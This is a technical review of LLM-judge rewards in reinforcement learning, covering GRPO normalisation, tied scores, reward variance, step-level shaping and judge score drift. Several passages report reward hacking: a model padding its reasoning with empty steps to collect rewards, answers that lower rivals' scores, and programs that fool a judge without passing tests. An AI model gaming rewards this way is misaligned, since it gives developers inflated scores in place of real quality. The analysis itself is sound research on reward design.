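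There is a good argument for keeping the division when the rewards are reliable. If a program checks mathematical answers and only one of eight is correct, that answer should be strongly reinforced. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each reduced to a single adjustable probability of success. On the hardest quarter of the prompts, the success rate reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. The arithmetic is the same for a lone 9 from a judge, so whether to keep the division depends on how often the judge's isolated high scores are right.

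### Groups with no signal

When every answer in a group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. He and colleagues call this advantage collapse. Researchers have measured how often it happens in tasks where a program marks each answer right or wrong. For a policy that succeeds with probability p, the chance that all G answers get the same mark is

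pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight answers, the chance that all of them get the same score is under 1% if p is 0.5 but 66% if p is 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the rates at which Llama-3.1-8B solved them. They found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, compared with 17% of groups of 64. Larger groups could not help with the 11.2% of problems that the model had solved in all 64 recorded attempts or in none.

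Rates in actual training runs are similar or higher. He and colleagues found that 28% to 45% of groups collapsed when they trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, measured 74% for a small Llama model that wrote four programs per task, most of which failed. Collapse can become more common as a policy improves. *PAPO* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-7B run in which the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% and accuracy levelled off.

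Collapse early in training predicted 62% of the variation in final accuracy across 245 runs by He and colleagues. Those runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which can affect collapse and accuracy independently, so the correlation doesn't show how much the missing signal reduced accuracy. The researchers got better evidence by intervening directly. When they detected a collapsed group, they added invented rewards to the calculation of the mean and standard deviation so that the real answers got non-zero advantages. Accuracy rose by four to six percentage points. This would be less useful with a judge that gives the same score to eight answers of different quality, because all eight would still receive the same advantage.

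These rates can't be used as estimates for a judge. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can give more values than a checker, which should make collapse rarer, but clustered scores make it more common. Suppose a judge gives each answer an 8 with probability 0.8, and a 7 or a 9 with probability 0.1 each. Two answers tie 66% of the time, close to GPT-5's tie rate in the best-of-N test. All the scores are then equal in 41% of groups of four and 17% of groups of eight. If the probability of an 8 rises to 0.95, 66% of groups of eight collapse.

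Equal scores from a judge may also hide more than equal scores from a checker. When a checker marks eight answers correct, they have all passed the test that the developer chose. *PAPO* objects that a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess then receive the same reward. A judge is supposed to detect that kind of difference.

### Accurate rankings that teach slowly

A judge can avoid ties and rank every answer correctly but still give rewards that differ so little that the policy learns slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and RLOO. The relevant quantity is the reward variance for a prompt, which equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn from the policy. An answer that the policy almost never writes adds little to this variance, even if its reward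 is very different from the others.

If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

This holds for the judge's reward and for true quality. If a judge halves every difference between scores, the variance falls to a quarter and the minimum time rises by a factor of about 1.6, though the actual slowdown may be greater. The proof works because a small variance makes the slope that training follows shallow and limits how quickly it can become steeper.

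To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its preferences and made a sixth by compressing the true reward without changing its ranking. They put all the rewards on a common scale and used them to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO. The table shows four of the rewards. Accuracy is the share of pairs of the policy's own answers that a reward ranked correctly.

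| Reward | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 0.660 |
| Model trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 0.587 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 1.000 |

The compressed reward improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of epochs, or passes through the training prompts, one inaccurate reward model worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the improvement in true quality correlated at 0.834 with variance and −0.283 with accuracy. These figures come from only a few reward models, and the researchers built one of them to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.940.

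Accuracy mattered more with longer training, as the inaccurate rewards stopped improving true quality sooner than the accurate ones and could eventually reduce it. Razin and colleagues also show that accuracy is enough for best-of-N selection, because a perfect ranking always selects the best response, however small the differences in score.

The theory applies most directly to methods that don't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so a judge that compresses all score differences equally does no harm until rounding turns small differences into ties. Without the division, compression also weakens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Halving the differences shifts that balance as much as doubling the penalty would.

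Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the judge. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward that trains one policy well can train another poorly, and they found the same in experiments with Pythia and Llama models. A judge that separates bad answers from decent ones may therefore work well for training a weak policy, but may give nearly the same score to every answer once the policy writes only decent ones.

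### The right order and the wrong choice

Compression can also change which behaviour training favours, even when the judge ranks every result correctly. Suppose a coding agent can repair a program with a cautious fix, which always produces a result worth 6, or with an ambitious rewrite, which is equally likely to produce a result worth 3 or 10. A judge scores results worth 3, 6 and 10 as 5, 7 and 8. The rewrite has the higher average value (6.5 against 6) but the lower average score (6.5 against 7), so training that maximises the average score favours the fix.

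| | True value | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious fix | 6 | 7 |
| Rewrite that fails | 3 | 5 |
| Rewrite that succeeds | 10 | 8 |
| Rewrite, on average | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The rewrite is better on average, but the judge gives the cautious fix a higher average reward. In a GRPO group with four cautious fixes, two failed rewrites and two successful ones, the true values would give the fixes an advantage of −0.10 and the rewrites an average of +0.10. The judge's scores give the fixes +0.23 and the rewrites an average of −0.23, so the update wrongly moves the policy toward cautious fixes, even though the judge's rank correlation with true quality is 1.00.

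The judge shrinks the top of the scale more than the bottom, which can change how policies rank. The step from 3 to 6 earns two points, but the larger step from 6 to 10 earns only one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum, so mixing two policies in equal parts gives a reward halfway between theirs. A conversion from one reward to another keeps all mixtures in the same order only if it preserves these halfway points, so it must be a straight line.

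This matters only when the agent has to trade one result against another. If it could produce the 10 every time, any judge that ranked the results correctly would teach it to do so. Some developers might prefer a reliable 6 to a gamble that yields a 3 half the time, and scores that flatten out near the top are a standard way to express that caution. But developers should choose that preference themselves, because one that comes from a judge that rarely gives a 9 or a 10 could differ from judge to judge.

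Correct scores don't entirely remove the problem in GRPO. *Honesty Is a Race* cites an analysis of a choice between a reliable reward and an unreliable one. In that analysis, dividing by the standard deviation of a small group meant that the preference no longer switched at the point where the two average rewards were equal.

### Scoring every step

Agents often take dozens of steps, and one score for the whole attempt doesn't show which step went wrong. Some systems therefore score each step. If they add up the scores, a constant shift no longer cancels, because longer attempts collect it more often. Compare an agent that takes ten aimless steps, each scored 0.5, with one that finishes the task in four good steps, each scored 0.8:

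| | Ten aimless steps | Four good steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Sum after subtracting 0.5 per step | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Sum after subtracting 0.9 per step | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Summing the unadjusted step scores gives the aimless agent a higher total than the good one. Subtracting 0.5 from each step's score puts the good agent ahead, as would subtracting any other amount above 0.3. An anchor that lowers every step's score by 0.4 would therefore make training favour the good agent, though only by accident. Subtracting 0.9 also keeps the good agent ahead of the aimless one, but both totals are then negative, so an agent that stops before its first step outscores them with a total of 0.

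Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this kind of wandering in a small Qwen2 model. They rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics problems and added scores for each reasoning step from a reward model trained for that purpose. The Qwen2 model learned to write more and more steps, some of them only a single word or an emoji. In one solution, useful steps scored 0.93 to 0.98 and empty ones only 0.12 to 0.20, but there were so many empty steps that the rewards added up to 146.42. The reward model correctly gave the empty steps low scores, but this did not discourage them because any score above zero still added to the total.

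The theory of reward shaping explains which extra rewards are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked when a developer can add rewards to guide an agent without changing its best policy. The safe additions have the form

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here the potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and the discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the additions along a path sum to the final potential minus the initial one, so they cancel over any detour that returns to its starting state. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition can make a worse policy optimal in some environments.

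Klassen's (2016) presentation of the theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* uses the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at the destination. If each move in the right direction also earns 3 points, riding in circles forever becomes better than arriving. In an earlier experiment, a simulated rider did this, circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the route instead has potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the cyclist gains 3 points for each move forward and loses 3 for each move back.

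For a judge, the equivalent is to score the work after each step and reward the change. Ten aimless steps that leave the work at 0.5 then earn nothing. An anchor shared by all the scores cancels again, but one that appears only from the second step onwards creates a false loss between the first two scores. Without discounting, the theorem also requires the final state to have zero potential. If a developer keeps the judge's final score instead, the agent is trained to raise that score, and the guarantee no longer applies.

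Gao and colleagues tried two methods, and both made training more stable. One rewarded the difference in score between neighbouring steps. The other subtracted a threshold from each step's score and replaced any positive result with zero, so that extra steps could never add to the reward. Without that replacement, a step scored 0.8 against a threshold of 0.5 would still earn 0.3, and an agent could collect that twice by splitting the step in two. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness in its own method, which identifies steps by their labels.

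Other systems change the meaning of zero or stop adding up the scores. The judge in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) rates each action of a phone-operating agent +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it led the agent off course. *SeekJudge* (2026) averages the step scores of computer-using agents, which removes the reward for simply taking more steps. But an agent can still raise its average by adding easy steps. For example, three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7, and three more steps at 0.9 would raise this to 0.8.

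### Rewards that depend on what came before

Standard reinforcement learning theory, including the theorem on shaping, defines a reward as a function of the current state, the action and the next state. This assumption fails if the judge's score depends on earlier scores that the agent doesn't observe. If the judge gives the earlier score a weight of one quarter, a step that deserves 4.0 gets 3.25 after an earlier score of 1.0 and 3.95 after one of 3.8. The agent observes the same state and action in both cases, so it can't distinguish the difference in reward from noise.

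The effect isn't only noise, because the agent's own earlier steps produced the earlier scores. In a task with three steps, let each score after the first be three quarters of the step's quality plus a quarter of the previous score. An extra point of quality then adds this much to the total reward:

| Step improved by one point | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| First | 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 1.31 |
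| Second | 0.75 + 0.1875 = 0.94 |
| Third | 0.75 |

The same improvement adds 75% more reward in the first step than in the third. Training would favour an agent that starts well, even if the last step matters most to the user.

Showing the agent the earlier scores would restore the standard assumption, since they would become part of the state. Klassen's presentation has a similar case where an agent must collect numbered flags in order and the state records which ones it already has. But the agent could then learn to influence later scores through earlier ones. If a judge gave higher scores after a low one, for instance, the agent might increase its total reward by deliberately starting weakly.

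Answers in the same GRPO group can also affect one another's rewards if the judge reads several of them in one prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the group mean then changes the objective. On average, the update credits each answer with its own reward minus the average reward of the others, so an answer can gain by lowering the others' scores. If showy formatting in one of eight answers lowers the judge's scores for the other seven by 0.3, the group mean falls by about 0.26, and the showy answer's advantage rises by the same amount before any division by the standard deviation.

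Gao and colleagues tested the theory with rewards for diversity and for matching the spread of human opinion, not with anchored judges. The theory predicted that, with two answers per survey question, GRPO would make a model settle on the majority answer, and it did. The squared error between the model's answers and the human distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Their proof assumes that the reward depends symmetrically on the other answers in the group, which may not hold for a judge that always reads them in the same order. Scoring each answer in a separate call, with no other answers or scores in the prompt, prevents the other answers from affecting its score.

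## Training language models with coarse, fine and saturated judge scores

If ties weaken training as the arithmetic predicts, a policy should learn more from a judge that gives finer scores. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with either true-or-false judgments or ratings from 0 to 10. They used GRPO with eight answers per question, and took the questions from the medical and scientific sets that Gunjal and colleagues released, which have about 7.5 criteria per question. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, assessed one criterion per call.

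The training code adds up the verdicts on all the criteria, so even the true-or-false version produces a graded reward rather than a pass-or-fail one. Seven equally weighted criteria give eight possible totals with true-or-false verdicts and 71 with ratings.

### How often the answers tied

Zhang and colleagues tracked the tie rate and the uniformity rate during training. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that have equal rewards, averaged over the groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all eight rewards are equal. Such groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

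In their example, six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The six equal scores form 15 tied pairs out of 28, a tie rate of 53.6%. The advantages are about 0.47 for each answer scoring 0.8, −0.28 for the one scoring 0.6 and −2.56 for the one scoring 0. The policy still learns a good deal from this group about what to avoid, but it learns nothing about which of the six top-scoring answers to prefer.

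With true-or-false verdicts, the tie rate over the first 80 training steps ranged from 26.3% to 38.0% across eight combinations of policy, judge and field, and the uniformity rate ranged from 2.6% to 8.4%. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations and the uniformity rate in seven. Because few groups were uniform with true-or-false verdicts, most of any benefit from ratings had to come from separating tied answers in groups that already provided some signal.

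### Ratings against true-or-false verdicts

A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the trained policies on two test sets per field. The table shows how many points (out of 100) a policy gained when it trained on ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts. The figure in brackets is the standard deviation between repeated runs of whichever version varied more.

| Policy | Judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
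|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | −0.1 (0.7) | −1.1 (1.4) | +2.9 (7.1) | +3.1 (1.9) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | +0.6 (1.4) | +0.5 (0.6) | +1.9 (2.8) | +1.5 (0.6) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | −0.8 (0.8) | +0.2 (0.8) | −0.3 (1.3) | −1.1 (0.5) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | +0.8 (0.4) | +0.5 (0.5) | +3.2 (1.4) | −0.2 (1.1) |

Ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 23% of the time. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons and gained 1.1 points on average, while with Qwen2.5-3B they did better in only three of eight. Even the GPT-OSS-20B result is weaker evidence than it looks, because each trained policy supplies two of the eight comparisons.

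Most of the gaps are also no larger than the variation between runs, shown in brackets. Of the five that are larger, four favour ratings, and three of those four were obtained with the stronger judge.

In a further test with Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge, ratings did better on three of four test sets. The scores are the best from any checkpoint, with no repeated runs, so they add little evidence.

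### Less accurate ratings, better policies

GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger judge, usually trained better policies with ratings than with true-or-false verdicts, but not because its ratings were more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of three larger models, GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with true-or-false verdicts in all four combinations of policy and field. Qwen2.5-3B was more accurate with ratings in three of the four.

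However, the two accuracy figures are hard to compare. A true-or-false verdict is scored as either right or wrong, while a rating loses 0.1 for every point it differs from the larger models' average. If an answer plainly meets a criterion and the larger models rate it 10, a judge that says "true" scores 1.0 and a judge that gives an 8 scores 0.8, though both recognised that the answer meets the criterion.

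The same applies to stability. Ratings agreed better across repeated calls in seven of eight cases, but a switch between 7 and 8 counts as a change of only 0.1, while a switch between true and false counts as a change of 1. In training, that one-point change can decide which of two equally good answers GRPO reinforces. A lower tie rate can therefore come from noise as well as better discrimination, as with InternLM, whose broken ties matched GPT-4's preferences no more often than chance.

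### The critique before or after the verdict

The comparison may also have changed the order of score and explanation along with the scale. The published prompt for ratings asks for the score first, whereas the default true-or-false prompt asks for the explanation first. Zhang and colleagues tested this order separately, using only true-or-false verdicts, and found that it matters.

In 12 of 16 comparisons, putting the verdict before the critique gave a better average result than either putting the critique first or leaving it out. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the verdict-first format beat the critique-first format in all eight cases, by 1.8 points on average. With GPT-OSS-20B, the average difference was close to zero.

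Zhang and colleagues suggest anchoring as one possible explanation. A weak judge may write a mistaken critique, which then pulls its verdict in the wrong direction. They did not test this conjecture. Such a critique also isn't strictly an anchor, because it concerns the quality of the answer. But the idea fits the earlier finding that step-by-step analysis made GPT-4.1 more susceptible to a prior score.

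Their third format, which leaves out the critique, provides a partial check. A language model writes its reply in order, so a critique that follows the verdict can't influence it. Leaving out the critique should therefore remove the supposed anchor as well as moving the critique to the end does. With Qwen2.5-3B, leaving it out raised the policies' scores by only 0.8 points on average, less than half the gain from moving it. Some of the larger gain may have come from telling the judge that it would have to justify its verdict, or from chance. The verdict-first format also made judges more lenient, so they recognised more of the criteria an answer met but missed more of those it failed.

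Because the order matters, the fairest test of the scale compares ratings with true-or-false verdicts when both come first. The published averages make this possible:

| Judge | Comparisons won by ratings | Average gain from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 of 8 | +1.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 of 8 | −1.5 points |

If the runs used the prompts as published, the benefit of ratings depends more on the judge than one would guess from the overall figure of 10 wins in 16. Ratings from the stronger judge helped, while those from the weaker judge did harm. These runs come closest to isolating scale use, though the rating prompt also instructs the judge to name what is missing whenever it gives a score below 10.

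### More ties without worse policies

Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of ratings largely to the lower tie rate, but their other experiments make this doubtful. Moving the verdict ahead of the critique increased Qwen2.5-3B's tie rate in all four combinations of policy and field, yet the policies improved on every test set.

In a separate experiment, the judge assessed all the criteria in one call instead of a separate call for each. This increased the tie rate in seven of eight combinations and the uniformity rate in all eight. The policies did better with this format in only six of 16 comparisons. The table shows four cases in which a change of format increased the tie rate. Its last column gives the changes on the two test sets for that field.

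| Change of format | Policy, judge and field | Tie rate | Uniformity rate | Change in test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict before critique | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, medicine | 36.3% → 43.7% | 7.3% → 12.6% | +1.3, +0.9 |
| No critique | Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | 34.8% → 69.4% | 6.2% → 38.8% | +0.1, +0.2 |
| All criteria in one call | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | 32.5% → 57.0% | 4.7% → 25.3% | −3.9, +0.4 |
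| All criteria in one call | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | 26.3% → 63.6% | 2.6% → 33.8% | −1.1, −2.2 |

The second row is the most surprising because the policy did no worse even though the tie rate doubled and more than a third of the groups became useless. The rates describe only the first 80 steps of a single run, while the test scores are averages over several runs, so that run may have been unusual. Another possible explanation is that the policy had more training data than it needed and could lose some groups without harm.

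The losses in the last two rows may have more to do with errors than with ties. With all the criteria in one call, Qwen2.5-3B output "true" more often at every position in the list, particularly in the first part and the middle. Its earlier verdicts were also in context when it generated the later ones, as in Stureborg and colleagues' experiments with several scores in one reply. The format changed both the accuracy of the verdicts and the number of ties, so these results don't isolate the effect of ties.

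### A prompted judge that gave almost everything full marks

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, describe a judge whose scores hardly varied at all. In their system, TraceLift, one model (the planner) writes out the reasoning for a programming task, and a second model that never changes (the executor) uses it to write the program. The planner's reward is

reward = 0.5 × pass + 0.5 × q × u

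Here pass is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and q is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning. The uplift u is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its rate without it, with each rate estimated from three attempts.

The full method gets q from a reward model trained on 6,000 groups of reasoning. Each group has one sound version and several deliberately flawed versions of the reasoning for a single problem. In one experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the reward model with a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored the reasoning out of 10 using the same rubric. The judge gave full marks to 573 of 600 logged samples (95.5%). The rescaled scores averaged 0.990, so the other 27 samples must have averaged about 0.78.

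A constant q leaves the planner with no information beyond the test results. If q is always 1 and the executor succeeds with probability p, the average reward is

0.5 × p + 0.5 × (p − p₀) = p − 0.5 × p₀

The success rate without the reasoning, p₀, is the same for every answer to a problem, so it cancels within a GRPO group. The reward then ranks the answers only by how often the executor succeeds with them. The table shows the share of programming tasks the system solved after training with each reward.

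| Reward | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (untrained planner) | 50.49% |
| Test results only | 52.28% |
| Test results, uplift and trained reward model | 54.89% |
| Test results, uplift and prompted judge | 51.55% |
| Test results and trained reward model, without uplift | 51.55% |

As the theory predicts, training with the nearly constant score did no better than training on test results alone. It scored 0.73 points lower, a difference of only about nine tasks out of roughly 1,230. Saturation wouldn't explain a loss, because with q close to 1 the reward still includes the uplift, which uses extra runs of the executor and should make the reward less noisy. The few scores below full marks may have skewed the planner's training, or the difference may be chance.

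The last row shows that more varied scores don't necessarily help. The trained reward model clearly separated good reasoning from bad, giving sound versions an average of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.27 on held-out mathematics problems. But adding its score directly to the test results, without multiplying it by the uplift, did no better than the saturated judge. An explanation can be fluent enough to deserve a high score without helping the executor.

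Han and colleagues' experiment does not isolate scale use either. The trained model had learned from thousands of comparisons between sound and flawed reasoning, and the prompted judge had not, so the two differed in what they could recognise as well as in how they spread their scores. A cleaner test would be to compress the trained model's scores into a narrow band near 1 and repeat the training.

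### One overall rating or a list of verdicts

In the best-known comparison of this kind, Gunjal and colleagues got a gain from showing the judge a list of criteria. The gain came from the information in the list and, again, not from scale use, since the judge scored from 1 to 10 with or without it. The sample reply that shows the judge the required format contains a rating of 7 in the prompt with criteria and 8 in the prompt without them, which could act as an anchor. Any resulting shift would mostly cancel within a group of answers to the same question, since they all share the same sample.

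The benefit of the criteria varied with the judge. In a separate set of runs, the list raised the policy's score by 4.7 points with Qwen-7B as the judge, 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.8 with Qwen-32B and 0.1 with Qwen-14B. The gain was largest with the smallest judge, perhaps because the list supplied information that a larger model would already have, but the gains don't otherwise follow judge size.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared the overall rating with a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts on the same criteria. With their weights, a list of three essential, two important and two optional criteria allows 24 different sums, while the overall rating has ten possible values. The overall rating still gave the best results. A coarser score can evidently be better if it combines the criteria more sensibly, for example by letting one dangerous error outweigh several minor virtues. The comparison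 doesn't show that coarse scores are better in themselves, because the two methods differ both in how they combine the criteria and in how many rewards are possible.

### Too coarse and too fine

A pass-or-fail reward can leave a policy with almost nothing to learn from. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 answers earned points under such a reward. Answers that met most of the criteria, with rubric scores as high as 0.92, earned none. The policy wrote six answers per question, so at most 21 of the 1,000 groups of answers could contribute to the update. Graded versions of the reward gave points to 62.2% of the answers.

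*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) gives a more theoretical argument against pass-or-fail verdicts. It treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. If every hidden score moves proportionally towards the cutoff or away from it, no verdict changes, so nobody who sees only the verdicts can detect the change. Cole constructed 14 such distortions for a judge with seven criteria. None could be detected from the verdicts, but all could be detected after adding a third grade, such as "partially met". Cole therefore recommends at least three grades. The argument concerns what can be detected from the scores and doesn't address whether a policy learns more from the third grade.

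Finer rewards can also reinforce wrong answers. When every answer in a group fails, a pass-or-fail reward produces no update, but a graded one reinforces the least bad failure. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to rate pairs of solutions and rewarded it for rating the correct one higher. In one case, the model rated the wrong solution higher and received −1. The average reward in its group was −1.125, so GRPO gave the mistake an advantage of +0.125. In an early batch, 18% of all attempts were failures with a positive advantage.

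Garg and colleagues avoided reinforcing the best of several failures by never letting the baseline fall below zero. For a model trained on programming tasks, this raised accuracy on mathematics from 60.2% to 61.7% but lowered accuracy on programming from 67.1% to 65.5%. Reinforcing the best failure therefore isn't always harmful, and for open-ended work it may be the only way for a weak policy to improve.

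With fine-grained rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also exaggerate tiny differences, as it did with the stray 9. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items, using the share of people who had named an item as the reward. If only one answer in a group matches anyone's choice, it can get the same advantage whether it matches one person out of 40 or all 40. In one run with Llama-3.2-3B, the policy's divergence from its reference version rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally on the same kind of reward with a control on answer length, so the division doesn't always have this effect.

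### Scores that drift to the top

A judge that starts with a useful spread of scores can lose it during training. An early example is *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which one model, Llama-3-8B, wrote answers, scored them out of 5 and then acted as a "meta-judge", choosing the better of two of its own judgements. Training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected text. In the first two of four rounds, the model learned from pairs of judgements as well as pairs of answers.

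In comparisons with a clear winner, the meta-judge preferred the judgement that gave the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. Each round therefore trained the judge to give higher scores, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds.

The researchers measured this increase on answers that all came from the original Llama-3-8B, so it reflects a change in how the judge used the scale rather than better answers. The measurement doesn't isolate the effect of that change on learning, because the same rounds also changed the model's answers and other aspects of its judging.

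The policy continued to improve despite the drift. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a set of chat prompts rose from 25.5% before the first round to 32.7% after two rounds and 39.4% after four. DPO uses only the order of two scores, so a general rise in scores does no harm until it creates ties. The researchers averaged 11 judgements per answer, which prevented many ties. Although the prompt asked for whole numbers, the judge had also begun to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, which preserved some distinctions near the top of the scale. Even so, the paper reports that ties were frequent and that the rising scores made the judge less able to tell answers apart.

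Scores can also converge because the answers become more alike. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own judgements over several rounds and had a fixed outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, score the preferred and rejected answers. The gap between their scores shrank to a ninth of its original size. The judge was fixed, so its scoring can't have become more generous, though it may be unable to distinguish answers that are all good. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar, which suggests that the texts had converged.

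The remedy Wang and colleagues tested supports this explanation. They took rejected answers from the original model whenever these scored lower than the current model's worst answer, so that each pair kept a clear difference in quality. The win rate on the same benchmark reached 29.4% after two rounds, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding after four. But they also took some of the preferred answers from a further-trained version of the model, so the wider quality gap may not explain all of the improvement.

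To tell the two causes apart, a developer can check for a change in the judge by scoring a fixed set of old answers with each new version of it, and for a change in the answers by scoring each new set with the old judge.

When the judge stays fixed during training, rising scores may be what the developer wants. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model to follow complex instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash checking about seven criteria per prompt. The number of validation answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. If those answers really meet every criterion, the model has learned the task. But they all receive the same reward, so further progress needs harder prompts or more criteria.

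High scores can also accumulate because the policy finds answers that the judge wrongly accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reproduced this without training by having a judge choose among up to 16 programs for each task. With one program per task, the judge accepted about 47%, while 27% passed the hidden tests. When it chose the best of 16, it accepted about 88% of its choices, but only 29% passed.

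## Ratings from vision-language models as rewards for embodied agents

An embodied agent acts through a body, such as a real or simulated robot. Its behaviour is recorded in camera images instead of text, so the judge has to be a vision-language model, which accepts both. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, had such a model rate a robot's behaviour as bad, average or good. Their method, ERL-VLM, trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these ratings, and this network supplies the reward at every step. This saves many calls to the judge, because a training run can take a million steps but uses at most 10,000 ratings.

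### From camera images to a policy

The researchers tested ERL-VLM in MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and in ALFRED, a simulated home where an agent follows written instructions. In MetaWorld, training repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts, and the code stores its states, actions and camera images in a buffer.
2. Every 5,000 steps, the code draws 50 images at random from the buffer.
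3. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, describes how far each image shows the task completed. A second prompt contains this description and asks for a rating.
4. The reward model trains on all the ratings collected so far.
5. The code recalculates the rewards for everything in the buffer, and the policy trains on them with a standard algorithm.

The MetaWorld prompt names the classes but does not define them. In ALFRED, the judge rates each action in a short series of images, and the prompt defines the classes. "Bad" means the task is not completed, and "good" means it is. "Average" covers partial completion and important moments, such as the target object coming into view.

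To train the reward model, ERL-VLM adapts a method from *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which used human ratings. The code adds up the predicted rewards in each segment (in MetaWorld, a single image) and rescales the totals so that they run from 0 to 1 within a batch. It then divides this range into one band per class, with boundaries b₀ = 0 to bₙ = 1. The probability that a segment with total R belongs to class i is

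P(i) = exp(−(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−(R − bⱼ)(R − bⱼ₊₁))

With three equal bands and R = 0.9, the probabilities are 0.24 for bad, 0.35 for average and 0.41 for good. Training changes the predicted rewards to make the class the judge chose more probable.

The code sets the boundaries so that each band holds as many segments as the judge put in that class. The classes therefore have no fixed values, and "average" doesn't count as half of "good". If a harsh judge rates some average attempts as bad, the lower boundary moves up, but the reward model can no longer learn from the ratings that those attempts were better than the truly bad ones.

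The reward model's output is continuous, so it can give different rewards to two images with the same rating, but it doesn't learn from the ratings which image is better. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes that the original loss pulls the totals in a class towards the middle of its band. With the formula above, this holds for the middle class, so the rewards may understate real differences between average attempts.

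*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that the original loss treats the classes as unordered, although a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. This is only partly right, because the probabilities depend on the order. In the example, a rating of "bad" fits the segment less well than "average" does, so it produces a larger loss.

### Why early ratings are mostly bad

An untrained policy rarely moves the drawer it is meant to open, so an accurate judge would rate most of the early images as bad. The ratings changed as expected during training. In MetaWorld, the share of good ratings rose. In ALFRED, the share of average ratings rose but the share of good ones stayed almost constant, because success comes only at the end of an attempt.

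A judge that always favoured "bad" wouldn't produce this rise, but a judge that is merely too harsh could. To separate harshness from a real shortage of successes, one has to compare the ratings with what actually happened. Suppose 1,000 images include 50 successes, and the judge can only answer bad or good:

| | Rated bad | Rated good | Accuracy | Successes rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 950 | 50 | 100% | 50 of 50 |
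| Judge that errs 10% of the time | 860 | 140 | 90% | 45 of 50 |
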